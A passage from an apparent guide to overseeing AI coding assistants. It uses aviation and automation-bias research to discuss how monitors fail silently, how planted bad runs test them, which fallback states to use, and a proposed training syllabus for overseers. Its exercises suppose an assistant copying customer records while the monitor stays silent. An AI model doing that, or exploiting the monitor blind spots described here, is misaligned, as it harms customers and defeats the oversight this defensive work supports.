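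Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person who was right to reject an instrument. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in charge at the center that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Within five minutes, Petrov decided that the alarm was false. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds.

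Stanislav Petrov said "I had a funny feeling in my gut" in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). But he gave other reasons for judging the missile warning false in the same interview and in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) adds an important reason that the newspaper left out.

| Reason | Source | What kind of reason it was | How strong it was |
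|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling in his gut | The Washington Post | Instinct | Unknown |
| The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which seemed too good to be true | BBC | Mostly instinct | Weak, since a real launch should pass them too |
| Nobody would start a war with five missiles | The Washington Post | Reasoning from what he had been taught | Fairly strong |
| The system was new and "raw" | The Washington Post | Knowledge of the instrument's record | Strong |
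| The satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch | Podvig | Cross-check | Strong |
| Ground radar showed no missiles | The Washington Post | Cross-check, but too early | Weak, since radar would not see missiles until some minutes later |

The pictures came from the same satellites as the alarm, so they were not fully independent of it. But investigators reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting, and an operator looking at the pictures did not rely on that software. The crew also checked the equipment and programs, but found nothing wrong.

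Petrov could not have had a trained instinct for real attacks, because he had never seen one. He might have had one for malfunctions, since he had worked with the system from the start. We can't tell from his interviews, which he gave years after the event, how much the feeling contributed.

He was also never certain. He told TIME in 2015 that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Given those odds, his report depended as much on the consequences of each possible mistake as on what he believed.

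The popular version of the story exaggerates how close the world came to war. In the BBC's account, Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but the other two accounts agree that the alert had already gone up the chain of command automatically. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything. At most, the leadership would have sent a preliminary command, which makes a later launch order possible. Podvig thinks others would probably have recognized the alarm as false anyway.

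One success is weak evidence that a person's judgment is reliable, and correctly dismissing an attack alarm is weaker evidence than most successes. Every alarm about a nuclear missile attack has so far been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record, and nobody can measure how often that officer would miss a real attack. Petrov was also not unusual in being right. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centers an order to go on alert, and staff at all but one recognized it as a mistake.

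Petrov's decision is better evidence for knowing an instrument's weaknesses and looking at its raw data. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, an early history by the same researcher, concludes that the system could apparently detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. The five-missile attack it reported was implausible, and it was also outside the range in which the system worked best.

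### Why people check a good instrument less

Petrov doubted a system he knew was unreliable. An overseer with a good monitor has less reason to doubt it and is more likely to stop checking. Suppose a monitor is wrong once in 1,000 readings and each check takes five minutes. Someone who checks every reading will find about one error every 83 hours, and the other 999 checks will make the work seem pointless.

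Psychologists call the resulting lack of checking automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, occurs when people follow an automated signal, or the absence of one, despite available evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found both problems in experts and beginners. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects teams, and the review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

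Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing and 33% when its reliability was constant. People who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all the failures.

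In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a computer aid for a simulated flight. When the aid didn't report an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted accurate gauges in plain view, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

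Professional pilots can make the same error. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator test in which a false message reported an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. An overseer who acts on an alarm should write down what other evidence there is at the time, because they may later remember evidence that wasn't there.

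More recent experiments have found similar effects in people working with AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess job applications with an AI's help. Those given a better AI were less accurate than those given a worse one, apparently because they made less effort. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, so experience reduced the effect, but much of it remained.

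Checking a reliable instrument less often is sometimes sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because a person watching several things should look least often at the most reliable one and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. The engineer can use the monitor's record to decide how many checks are justified, then make sure they happen. A fixed sample of 20 unflagged runs a week is harder to neglect than an instruction to stay alert.

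### Signs of failure

Regular checks cover only a sample, so the engineer also needs to recognize when to investigate the monitor itself. The most obvious sign is disagreement between readings. On flight 447 the speed displays differed from one another, and at Three Mile Island the pressure was falling while the water level rose, a combination the operators had never seen. The engineer might see the monitor report no access to customer data when the database server has recorded 40 queries.

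The majority of readings can be wrong. If ice blocks two of an aircraft's three speed probes, the two false readings may agree with each other and differ from the true one. AI monitors built on one model can also share an error, so the engineer should ask how each reading could have gone wrong before accepting the majority.

A reading that never changes is easier to overlook, because silence looks like good news. The monitor in the earlier examples flags 1,089 of every 100,000 runs. If the shop has 274 runs a day, or about 100,000 a year, the monitor should raise about three alarms a day. The chance of a day with none is

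(1 − 0.01089)²⁷⁴ ≈ 0.05

One silent day in 20 is therefore normal, but two in a row should happen only about once in 400 pairs of days. After a second silent day in a row, the engineer should check whether the monitor is still receiving the runs. The engineer should be especially suspicious of silence that follows a serious alarm when nobody has fixed the cause, as when the stall warning stopped on flight 447.

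The engineer can test a silent monitor by planting known bad cases among the real runs. A monitor that normally catches 90% of bad cases will catch six or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time. If its detection rate has fallen to 50%, that will happen 83% of the time, so ten planted cases a week would usually expose the decline within a week or two. The planted cases should be as varied as those in the original acceptance test, and a case should count as caught only if the alarm reaches the person on duty. Otherwise the engineer learns only that the monitor sent an alarm, just as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signaled to close.

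Planted cases can cause false alarms. Podvig describes how, in January 1978, the commander at a Soviet radar site ran a training program on the live computer to show a visiting official, without telling headquarters. Warning of the simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command center, and headquarters called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles' projected arrival. At the shop, someone other than the person on duty should keep a list of the planted cases and be reachable whenever one is running.

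The last sign is a change since the last acceptance test, and it appears before any reading goes wrong. The change may be a new model, a new task, a new tool or wider permissions. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket from Norway and apparently raised an alarm. The radar had measured correctly, but the rocket was much larger than any launched from that site before, and Norway's advance notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. The shop can avoid a similar mistake by recording the model's version with every run and marking the monitor as untested whenever the version changes.

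### What to fall back on

Pilots who lose their airspeed readings can't stop the aircraft while they find out why. They fly on known settings of pitch and engine power instead. This works because the aircraft's speed in level flight follows from quantities they can still measure or look up:

weight = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

In level flight, an aircraft's pitch matches the angle at which its wings meet the air, which mainly determines the lift coefficient. For a given weight and altitude, each pitch angle therefore corresponds to one speed, and the right thrust keeps the aircraft level at that speed. The attitude indicator and the engine controls don't depend on the Pitot probes, so they still work when the probes ice over. On flight 447, keeping the nose near 2.5 degrees and the thrust near its cruise setting would have kept the speed nearly unchanged.

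Under Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots first disconnect the automatic systems that might act on the false speed. If they think the flight is in immediate danger, they then set a pitch and thrust from memory, which above 10,000 feet are 5 degrees and climb power. Once the aircraft is safe, they level off and look up more exact values in a table. The table also gives the speed to expect, which helps them identify a display that is working again.

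An overseer can usually pause an AI system, but a shop can't leave its assistant paused for the week it takes to repair a monitor. It needs a restricted way of working that doesn't depend on the broken instrument. The engineer should first switch off whatever acts on that instrument's readings, such as a program that approves every command the monitor doesn't flag. The rest depends on what has failed:

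| What has failed | What to switch off | What to continue with |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor of the assistant's actions | Automatic approval of commands | Edits on a separate copy, with a person reviewing every run |
| A probe, after a change of model | The new model | The previous model, with the probe fitted to it |
| The log of database access | The assistant's access to the database | Tasks that need no customer data |
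| Nothing, but testers are uneasy and no test covers the problem | The wider release | The previous version, until someone has built a test |

Human review limits how much work can continue. At 15 minutes a run, one engineer can review about 30 runs in a working day, or 11% of the shop's usual 274. The shop should decide beforehand which jobs get those 30 reviews. If it keeps up the usual volume, the engineer will have about a minute and a half for each run, which is too little for a proper review.

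Returning to an earlier model also takes preparation. OpenAI had one available, but the full return took about a day because the company had to keep the service stable. In the meantime, it gave the model new instructions, which was much faster. The shop could prepare a stricter set of instructions for the first hour and keep a previous version that it has recently tried restoring. Older versions have faults too, but people have had time to find some of them.

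None of these settings is as dependable as pitch and power. Aerodynamics ties an aircraft's pitch to its speed, but nothing comparable guarantees that an assistant without database access is harmless. The engineer should therefore measure how the assistant behaves under the restrictions while the instruments still work, and record the results as a rough guide to what to expect when one fails. When a failed instrument seems to have recovered, the engineer should repeat the acceptance test before relaxing the restrictions.

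The crew of flight 447 had the right settings in writing, and all three pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The copilots still did not call for the procedure when the airspeed readings failed at 35,000 feet.

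## Train overseers to follow instruments and to doubt them

A simulator exercise was evidently not enough for the crew of flight 447. Flight schools try to teach something more dependable called instrument discipline, which is the habit of reading and cross-checking the instruments before acting on a sensation. An overseer of an AI system needs the same habit, plus enough doubt to notice when a monitor has gone wrong. Trainers have tried many ways of teaching both, but they have seldom measured whether the training changes how people behave.

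### The 1954 experiment

In the early 1950s, the foundation of an American association of private pilots asked the University of Illinois for a short course for pilots without instrument training who fly into cloud by accident. The course had to teach them to keep the aircraft upright and turn back to clear weather. In *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954) describe the course and how they tested it.

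They recruited 20 volunteers aged 19 to 60 who had never flown by instruments. To make the test difficult, they chose a Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engine aircraft that none of the volunteers had flown solo, and put its weight as far back as the rules allowed. Amber windows and blue goggles let the volunteers read the instrument panel but not see out. The instructors also covered the attitude indicator. That left an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a compass and a turn indicator, whose needle swings in the direction of the turn.

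On the first flight, each volunteer put on the goggles and tried to fly straight and level. Nineteen went into a graveyard spiral, and the twentieth pulled the nose up almost to a stall. They took 178 seconds on average to reach a dangerous condition, with a range of 20 to 480 seconds, and seven lasted little more than a minute. The average measures the time until an instructor had to step in, in an aircraft without a usable attitude indicator, although safety articles often present it as the time an untrained pilot has left to live in cloud.

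The instructors wanted the volunteers to fail and to know it. They started most flights only 1,750 feet above the ground, so that the ground would be "staring him in the face" when the pilot lifted the goggles. They let the pilot see the dive before they recovered from it. They also advised giving a second try to anyone who lost control within about 30 seconds, since that person might otherwise think he hadn't had time to settle down.

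Four lessons followed, each with about 40 minutes of flying. Including the tests, the volunteers spent an average of 2 hours and 3 minutes under the goggles, and two of them needed an extra lesson. In the final test, each had three trials of entering simulated cloud, turning back and descending under control. They succeeded in 59 of the 60 trials. In the other, the pilot forgot to reset the engine power and sank steadily until the instructor spoke up at about 100 feet.

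The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the pilots getting to know the aircraft. But familiarity alone can hardly explain a change from 20 failures in 20 first attempts to one failure in 60. A more serious gap is that Bryan and colleagues report no follow-up test, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the pilots remembered a year later.

### Why the pilots had to let go

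The instructors fixed a card to the instrument panel with five steps:

1. Take your hands off the control wheel.
2. Lower the landing gear, which slows the aircraft.
3. Reduce the power.
4. Set the trim to a marked position. Trim is an adjustment that makes an aircraft settle at a chosen speed by itself, in this case 95 miles an hour.
5. Set the power to a second mark, which holds the altitude at that speed.

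The pilot kept the turn needle centered with the rudder pedals throughout. Once the aircraft was steady, the pilot noted the compass heading, used the rudder to turn gently to the opposite heading, and flew back out.

The technique works because a light aircraft is stable in pitch but not in bank. If the pilot lets go, the nose rises and falls a few times and the aircraft returns to the speed set by the trim, but a small bank can grow into a spiral. The trim held the speed and the power setting held the altitude, so the pilot had only one needle to control.

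Flying slowly also protected the wings. When a pilot drops out of cloud in a dive and pulls up abruptly, the load on the wings is roughly

load in *g* = (speed / stalling speed)²

The Bonanza stalled at 65 miles an hour. At 200 miles an hour, the pull-up would put about 9 *g* on the wings, which could break at 6.6 *g*. At 95 miles an hour, it would put only about 2 *g* on them.

Bryan and colleagues considered "Hands Off" the hardest step psychologically, and in many respects the most important. A frightened pilot wants to grip the wheel and correct what feels wrong, but without instrument training is as likely to make the wrong movement as the right one. After the final test, the instructors invited everyone to try their own ideas. Two pilots thought they could smooth the rise and fall of the nose by holding the wheel. Their corrections came at the wrong moments and made the swings larger,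 and both soon let go.

An engineer who oversees a coding assistant may feel a similar urge to act, for example by asking the assistant to explain itself or telling it to fix the problem. Either request could change the evidence or produce another convincing explanation. Pausing the assistant first is less satisfying but safer, if the engineer has chosen a suitable safe state.

The course taught pilots how to escape bad weather, not how to fly through it on instruments. Other pilots objected that its graduates might feel able to keep flying in such weather. In response, after the study of the 20 volunteers, Bryan and colleagues added an exercise in which trainees tried to reach a particular place without seeing out. They expected every trainee to fail, and wanted them to discover in training that they couldn't do it. Similarly, an overseer who has learned to pause an AI system safely still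 has to call someone who can investigate it.

The experiment also shows how little an instrument helps someone who doesn't know how to use it. Some untrained pilots stare at the airspeed indicator and the altimeter, which respond late. They react to these delayed readings with increasingly violent climbs and dives until the aircraft breaks up. An engineer could make a similar mistake by tightening and loosening the assistant's permissions after each week's customer complaints, which arrive long after the runs that caused them. Experts Bryan and colleagues consulted could not explain why aircraft owners spent thousands of dollars on instruments and even autopilots but would not pay for lessons.

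### Whether disorientation training prevents accidents

The British Army began demonstrating disorientation in the air in 1982. In *The British Army Air Corps in-flight SD demonstration sortie*, Braithwaite describes how a pilot who is also a doctor takes three students up in a helicopter. One student closes their eyes and describes what the helicopter is doing while the others watch. In one exercise, the pilot turns steadily through a full circle, and the student comes to feel that the helicopter is flying straight. In another, the pilot climbs backwards from a hover or lands without the student noticing.

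The army's rate of disorientation accidents fell from 2.04 per 100,000 flying hours in 1971–1982 to 0.57 in 1983–1993. In Braithwaite's analysis, a difference this large had less than a 2% probability of arising by chance. But the army had also introduced automatic stabilization and radar altimeters, and later moved from one pilot to two on most flights. In 1991 it stopped counting some of the less damaging accidents. These changes would have lowered the rate, while the growing use of night-vision goggles would have raised it. Braithwaite reasonably concludes that the flights contributed to the improvement, but the size of their contribution is unknown.

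Later figures are less encouraging. The British military survey that Stott describes found the same rate of helicopter disorientation accidents in 1993–2002 as in 1983–1992. This suggests that any benefit from the army's flights stopped growing, but it doesn't contradict the earlier fall, because both periods came after the flights began and the survey covered all the British forces. *British Army Air Corps Accidents, 1991-2010* (Gaydos, Adams and Curry, 2014) found that disorientation was still a persistent cause of accidents on operations.

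Kim and Kirollos reviewed military reports and saw no overall decline in disorientation, although one report found that it fell in military helicopters between 2003 and 2011. Flight Safety Foundation describes a search of seven accident databases in which the number of disorientation events rose slightly. The researchers did not know the number of flights, so they could not tell whether flying had become more or less dangerous.

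Training could still be preventing accidents. Pilots now fly more often at night and in other difficult conditions, and nobody knows how many would crash without training. Kim and Kirollos also found that military courses hardly changed between 2006 and 2016, so there was little reason to expect the accident rate to fall again. The British Army's training flights would be worth the money even if they prevented few accidents. They cost about $150 a student, and almost 14 years of them cost less than a tenth of the price of the army's cheapest helicopter.

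Pilots like the training. In *An Internal Validation of the British Army Spatial Disorientation Sortie*, Hiatt and Braithwaite collected 265 questionnaires straight after the flights, and about 90% of respondents felt more aware of disorientation than before. But the programmers in METR's first trial also felt that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down. A questionnaire can show that trainees found a demonstration convincing, but not that they will look at the instruments a year later.

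### What lectures, demonstrations and refreshers can do

Eleven of the 13 pilots Dixon and colleagues interviewed said training helped them recognize disorientation, perhaps sooner than they otherwise would have. The training had much less direct influence on how they recovered. That matches the purpose of the British Army's flights, after which the doctor reminds students that they have not learned to overcome disorientation. Flight instructors teach recovery separately, by putting the aircraft into unusual attitudes and having the student level it.

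A weakness of demonstrations, as one of the pilots said, is that the trainee knows the illusion is coming. Stott similarly objects that rotating chairs and similar devices produce strange sensations, which prompt a trained pilot to check the instruments. But in most disorientation accidents, the pilot notices nothing strange. Stott would therefore use ordinary simulators to put pilots in risky situations, such as a take-off into cloud, while other tasks compete for their attention.

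British helicopter crews have tried this. *Spatial Disorientation Scenarios for the AW159 Helicopter Within a Synthetic Training Environment* (2023) describes ten disorientation scenarios that instructors included in broader simulator training. It also draws on a survey of the crews. Stott considers motion much less important than workload in such simulators, but Kim and Kirollos cite a study in which pilots trained with motion recovered from disorientation better than those trained without it. Both may be right, since a pilot can learn to expect disorientation in a stationary simulator but may need to feel motion to practice ignoring it.

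A demonstration can also teach the wrong lesson. In one of the British Army's exercises, the helicopter flies straight and level, but students with their eyes closed report climbs, descents and turns. In another, the pilot begins a descending turn too gentle to feel. Students who remember the first exercise usually say that nothing is happening, then open their eyes close to the ground. They have learned that their sensations are unreliable, but have wrongly concluded that feeling nothing means the flight is level. An engineer who had practiced only on alarming runs that turned out to be harmless could make the same mistake, so a course also needs to include harmful runs that seem normal.

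Of the seven forces that Kim and Kirollos compare, one gives refresher training every year and the others every three to five years. Five of the seven evaluate their training with a written exam, which tests whether pilots can describe disorientation, though the training is meant to help them notice it. Polish researchers came closer to testing that by recording pilots' eye movements and control inputs in a simulator. The researchers detected disorientation in 60% of the flights, and in about a third of those the pilots did nothing to counter it.

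For overseers, these results suggest a different use for each method:

| Method | What pilots gain from it | A version for overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Knowledge of when disorientation is likely | Explain which judgments get no feedback and what each monitor can't detect |
| Demonstration | Personal experience of being wrong | Show trainees their own confident mistakes |
| Recovery practice | The right actions under stress | Pause a running system and look for independent evidence |
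| Refresher | Probably some protection against forgetting, but nobody has established the best interval | Repeat the exercises, particularly after a change of model |

### Practice with an aid that fails

Pilots mainly have to learn to distrust themselves, but people who work with automation also have to learn when to distrust the machine, and warning them has little effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested an alternative to warnings with 23 engineering students who operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair.

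The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and they learned after each training unit which faults they had overlooked. In the later test, the aid correctly handled nine faults and then missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practiced with missed alarms.

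When the aid missed another fault, the difference almost disappeared, with 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failing to notice. The warned students had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others learned in training. The training is valuable because it lets students experience the aid's first failure where it does no harm.

The lesson did not extend to other kinds of failure. On the last fault of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74 percent of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. The reverse happened in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

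Checking more readings would not have prevented every wrong repair, because about a fifth of the students who chose one had already looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. The students who rejected the false diagnosis had been more thorough on earlier faults, checking 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who accepted it.

These results partly conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. Training had a large effect on missed alarms, but the students were few and took the test the same day they were trained. They did not improve on false diagnoses, which supports the review's conclusion. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affect its users more strongly than its successes do. A trainer who overdoes the staged failures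 could therefore produce overseers who ignore a good monitor.

An engineer should practice with both kinds of failure, because practicing with only one would probably leave them unprepared for the other. In one exercise, the monitor gives no alert while the assistant copies customer records. In another, the monitor raises a justified alarm but identifies the wrong file, and the engineer has to find the right one.

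### Planted cases for rare events

Real failures are too rare to give overseers practice. In the running example, only about one in 9,900 runs that the monitor doesn't flag is bad. An engineer who read 20 of them a week would come across a bad one about once every ten years.

Airports have the same problem, because hardly any passengers carry a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the weapon, a message explains that it was a test. If not, the message points out the miss. Supervisors can also use the records to measure how well each screener is doing.

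Laboratory work explains why this might help. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The same benefit is harder to show at an airport, because nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss.

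If a colleague adds two planted bad runs a week to the engineer's 20, about 9% of the runs the engineer reads will be bad. The engineer should learn the answer soon after each verdict. The colleague has to keep inventing new cases, or the engineer will learn to recognize the colleague's style instead of the assistant's mistakes. Everyone should know that some runs are planted, and treat each suspicious run as real until the colleague says otherwise.

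### Deciding before seeing the answer

Changing the interface is enough to encourage some habits. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation did.

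People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance, so a popular training tool may be a poor one. The designs worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment predates today's models, but people's reactions to advice have probably changed less than the advice itself. A monitor could likewise hide its alarm until the engineer has recorded a verdict.

Very short lessons can also help, at least for a while. In *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces*, Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) taught people for about five minutes to look for flaws such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Among people with ordinary ability, those with training caught 51% of the AI-made faces, compared with 31% for those without. Among people exceptionally good at recognizing faces, the figures were 64% and 41%.

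Guessing would catch 50%, so the ordinary participants were mostly no longer being misled but were not yet good at the task. The lesson also taught the flaws of one image generator. A newer generator may draw teeth correctly, and the lesson would then fail as Annotator 3's clues did. A course for overseers should therefore spend more time on habits that still work when the model changes, such as opening the log, than on lists of suspicious phrases.

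### Skills that fade when AI does the work

Overseers can lose what they learn in training. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when a person has to take over from an automatic system, something has probably gone wrong, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Yet automation has usually taken away the everyday practice that maintains those skills.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the decline can be quick. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points,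 with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation for the fall, but this observational study can't prove it. All 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the fall. But the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier, since the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

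A randomized trial found a similar problem in people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer of a coding assistant needs most. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who handed the work over to it.

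This trial measured learning within a single session and provides no direct evidence about experienced engineers. Together with the colonoscopy study, it is still a good reason to keep some practice free of AI. The engineer could review a few runs each week without the monitor or an AI summary, and write a small change to the website by hand every month. This would slow the work somewhat, and the engineer's weekly scores would show whether it is worthwhile.

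### A proposed syllabus

The following course for overseers is a proposal. Evidence supports several of its parts, but the combination and the pass marks are untested.

1. **Show trainees their own confident errors.** Each trainee reads 20 finished runs, ten of them bad, and writes down a verdict and a probability before seeing the log. The instructor then goes through the mistakes about which the trainee felt surest. The runs should be ordinary ones. In 1954 every pilot was going to lose control, but some overseers will judge well, and they should hear that too.
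2. **Practice pausing.** The instructor interrupts the trainee's other work with an alarm. The trainee puts the assistant in the right safe state, writes down both judgments and opens an independent record, without first asking the assistant for an explanation. A card beside the screen lists the steps.
3. **Practice on planted cases.** The trainee reviews a mixture of bad and harmless runs, decides before seeing the monitor's verdict, and may then use every instrument before giving a final answer.
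4. **Remove or falsify an instrument.** The instructor does this without notice, during an exercise that seems to be about something else. Sometimes the monitor misses a bad run, and sometimes it gives a false reading.
5. **Score the results.** The instructor keeps separate scores for bad runs missed, harmless runs flagged and instrument failures overlooked.
6. **Repeat.** Planted cases continue every week. The trainee retakes the whole test every six months and whenever the developer replaces the model.

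Each exercise after the first has a pass mark:

| Exercise | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Pausing | The right safe state within one minute in all 10 drills |
| Planted cases | At least 24 of 30 bad runs caught, and no more than 6 of 30 harmless runs flagged |
| Missed alarms | At least 8 of 10 noticed |
| False readings | At least 8 of 10 rejected |

The test has enough cases that luck seldom decides the result. A trainee who catches 90% of bad runs on average will catch at least 24 of 30 about 97% of the time, while one who averages 60% will do so about 2% of the time. The limit on flagged harmless runs stops people from passing by flagging everything. With ten missed alarms, a trainee who notices half of them on average has about a 5% chance of noticing eight or more.

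At ten minutes a run, the test's 60 planted cases alone take ten hours, so the shop would spread them over several weeks. A company could shorten the test for overseers whose systems can do little damage, but more overseers would then pass by luck.

### How to test the syllabus

A trial would randomly assign overseers to this syllabus or to the same number of hours of lectures and written case studies. Both groups would receive the same warnings about monitors, to isolate the effect of practice. One week and six months after the course, the researchers would plant bad runs in both groups' ordinary work without announcing when. They would count misses and false alarms, and measure the time spent on reviews.

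Suppose overseers who have only attended lectures miss 40% of the planted cases, and the syllabus reduces this to 25%. If every case were independent, the trial would need about 150 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cases judged by the same person are not independent, since a careless overseer will miss several. The number of overseers needed in each group is therefore

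overseers = (*n* / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the 150 cases, *m* is the number each overseer judges, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each overseer judges ten cases and *ρ* is 0.1, which is a guess, the trial needs 29 overseers in each group. Few companies employ 58 overseers, so several would have to run the trial together.

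If misses fell but false alarms rose sharply, that would not be enough to recommend the course, because the trainees might only have become more suspicious. If the benefit vanished after six months, the next trial should compare refreshers at different intervals, which the air forces in Kim and Kirollos's review have apparently never done. The researchers should also replace the AI model partway through the trial. If the trained overseers then did no better than the others, they would have learned how one model behaves instead of how to check any model's work.
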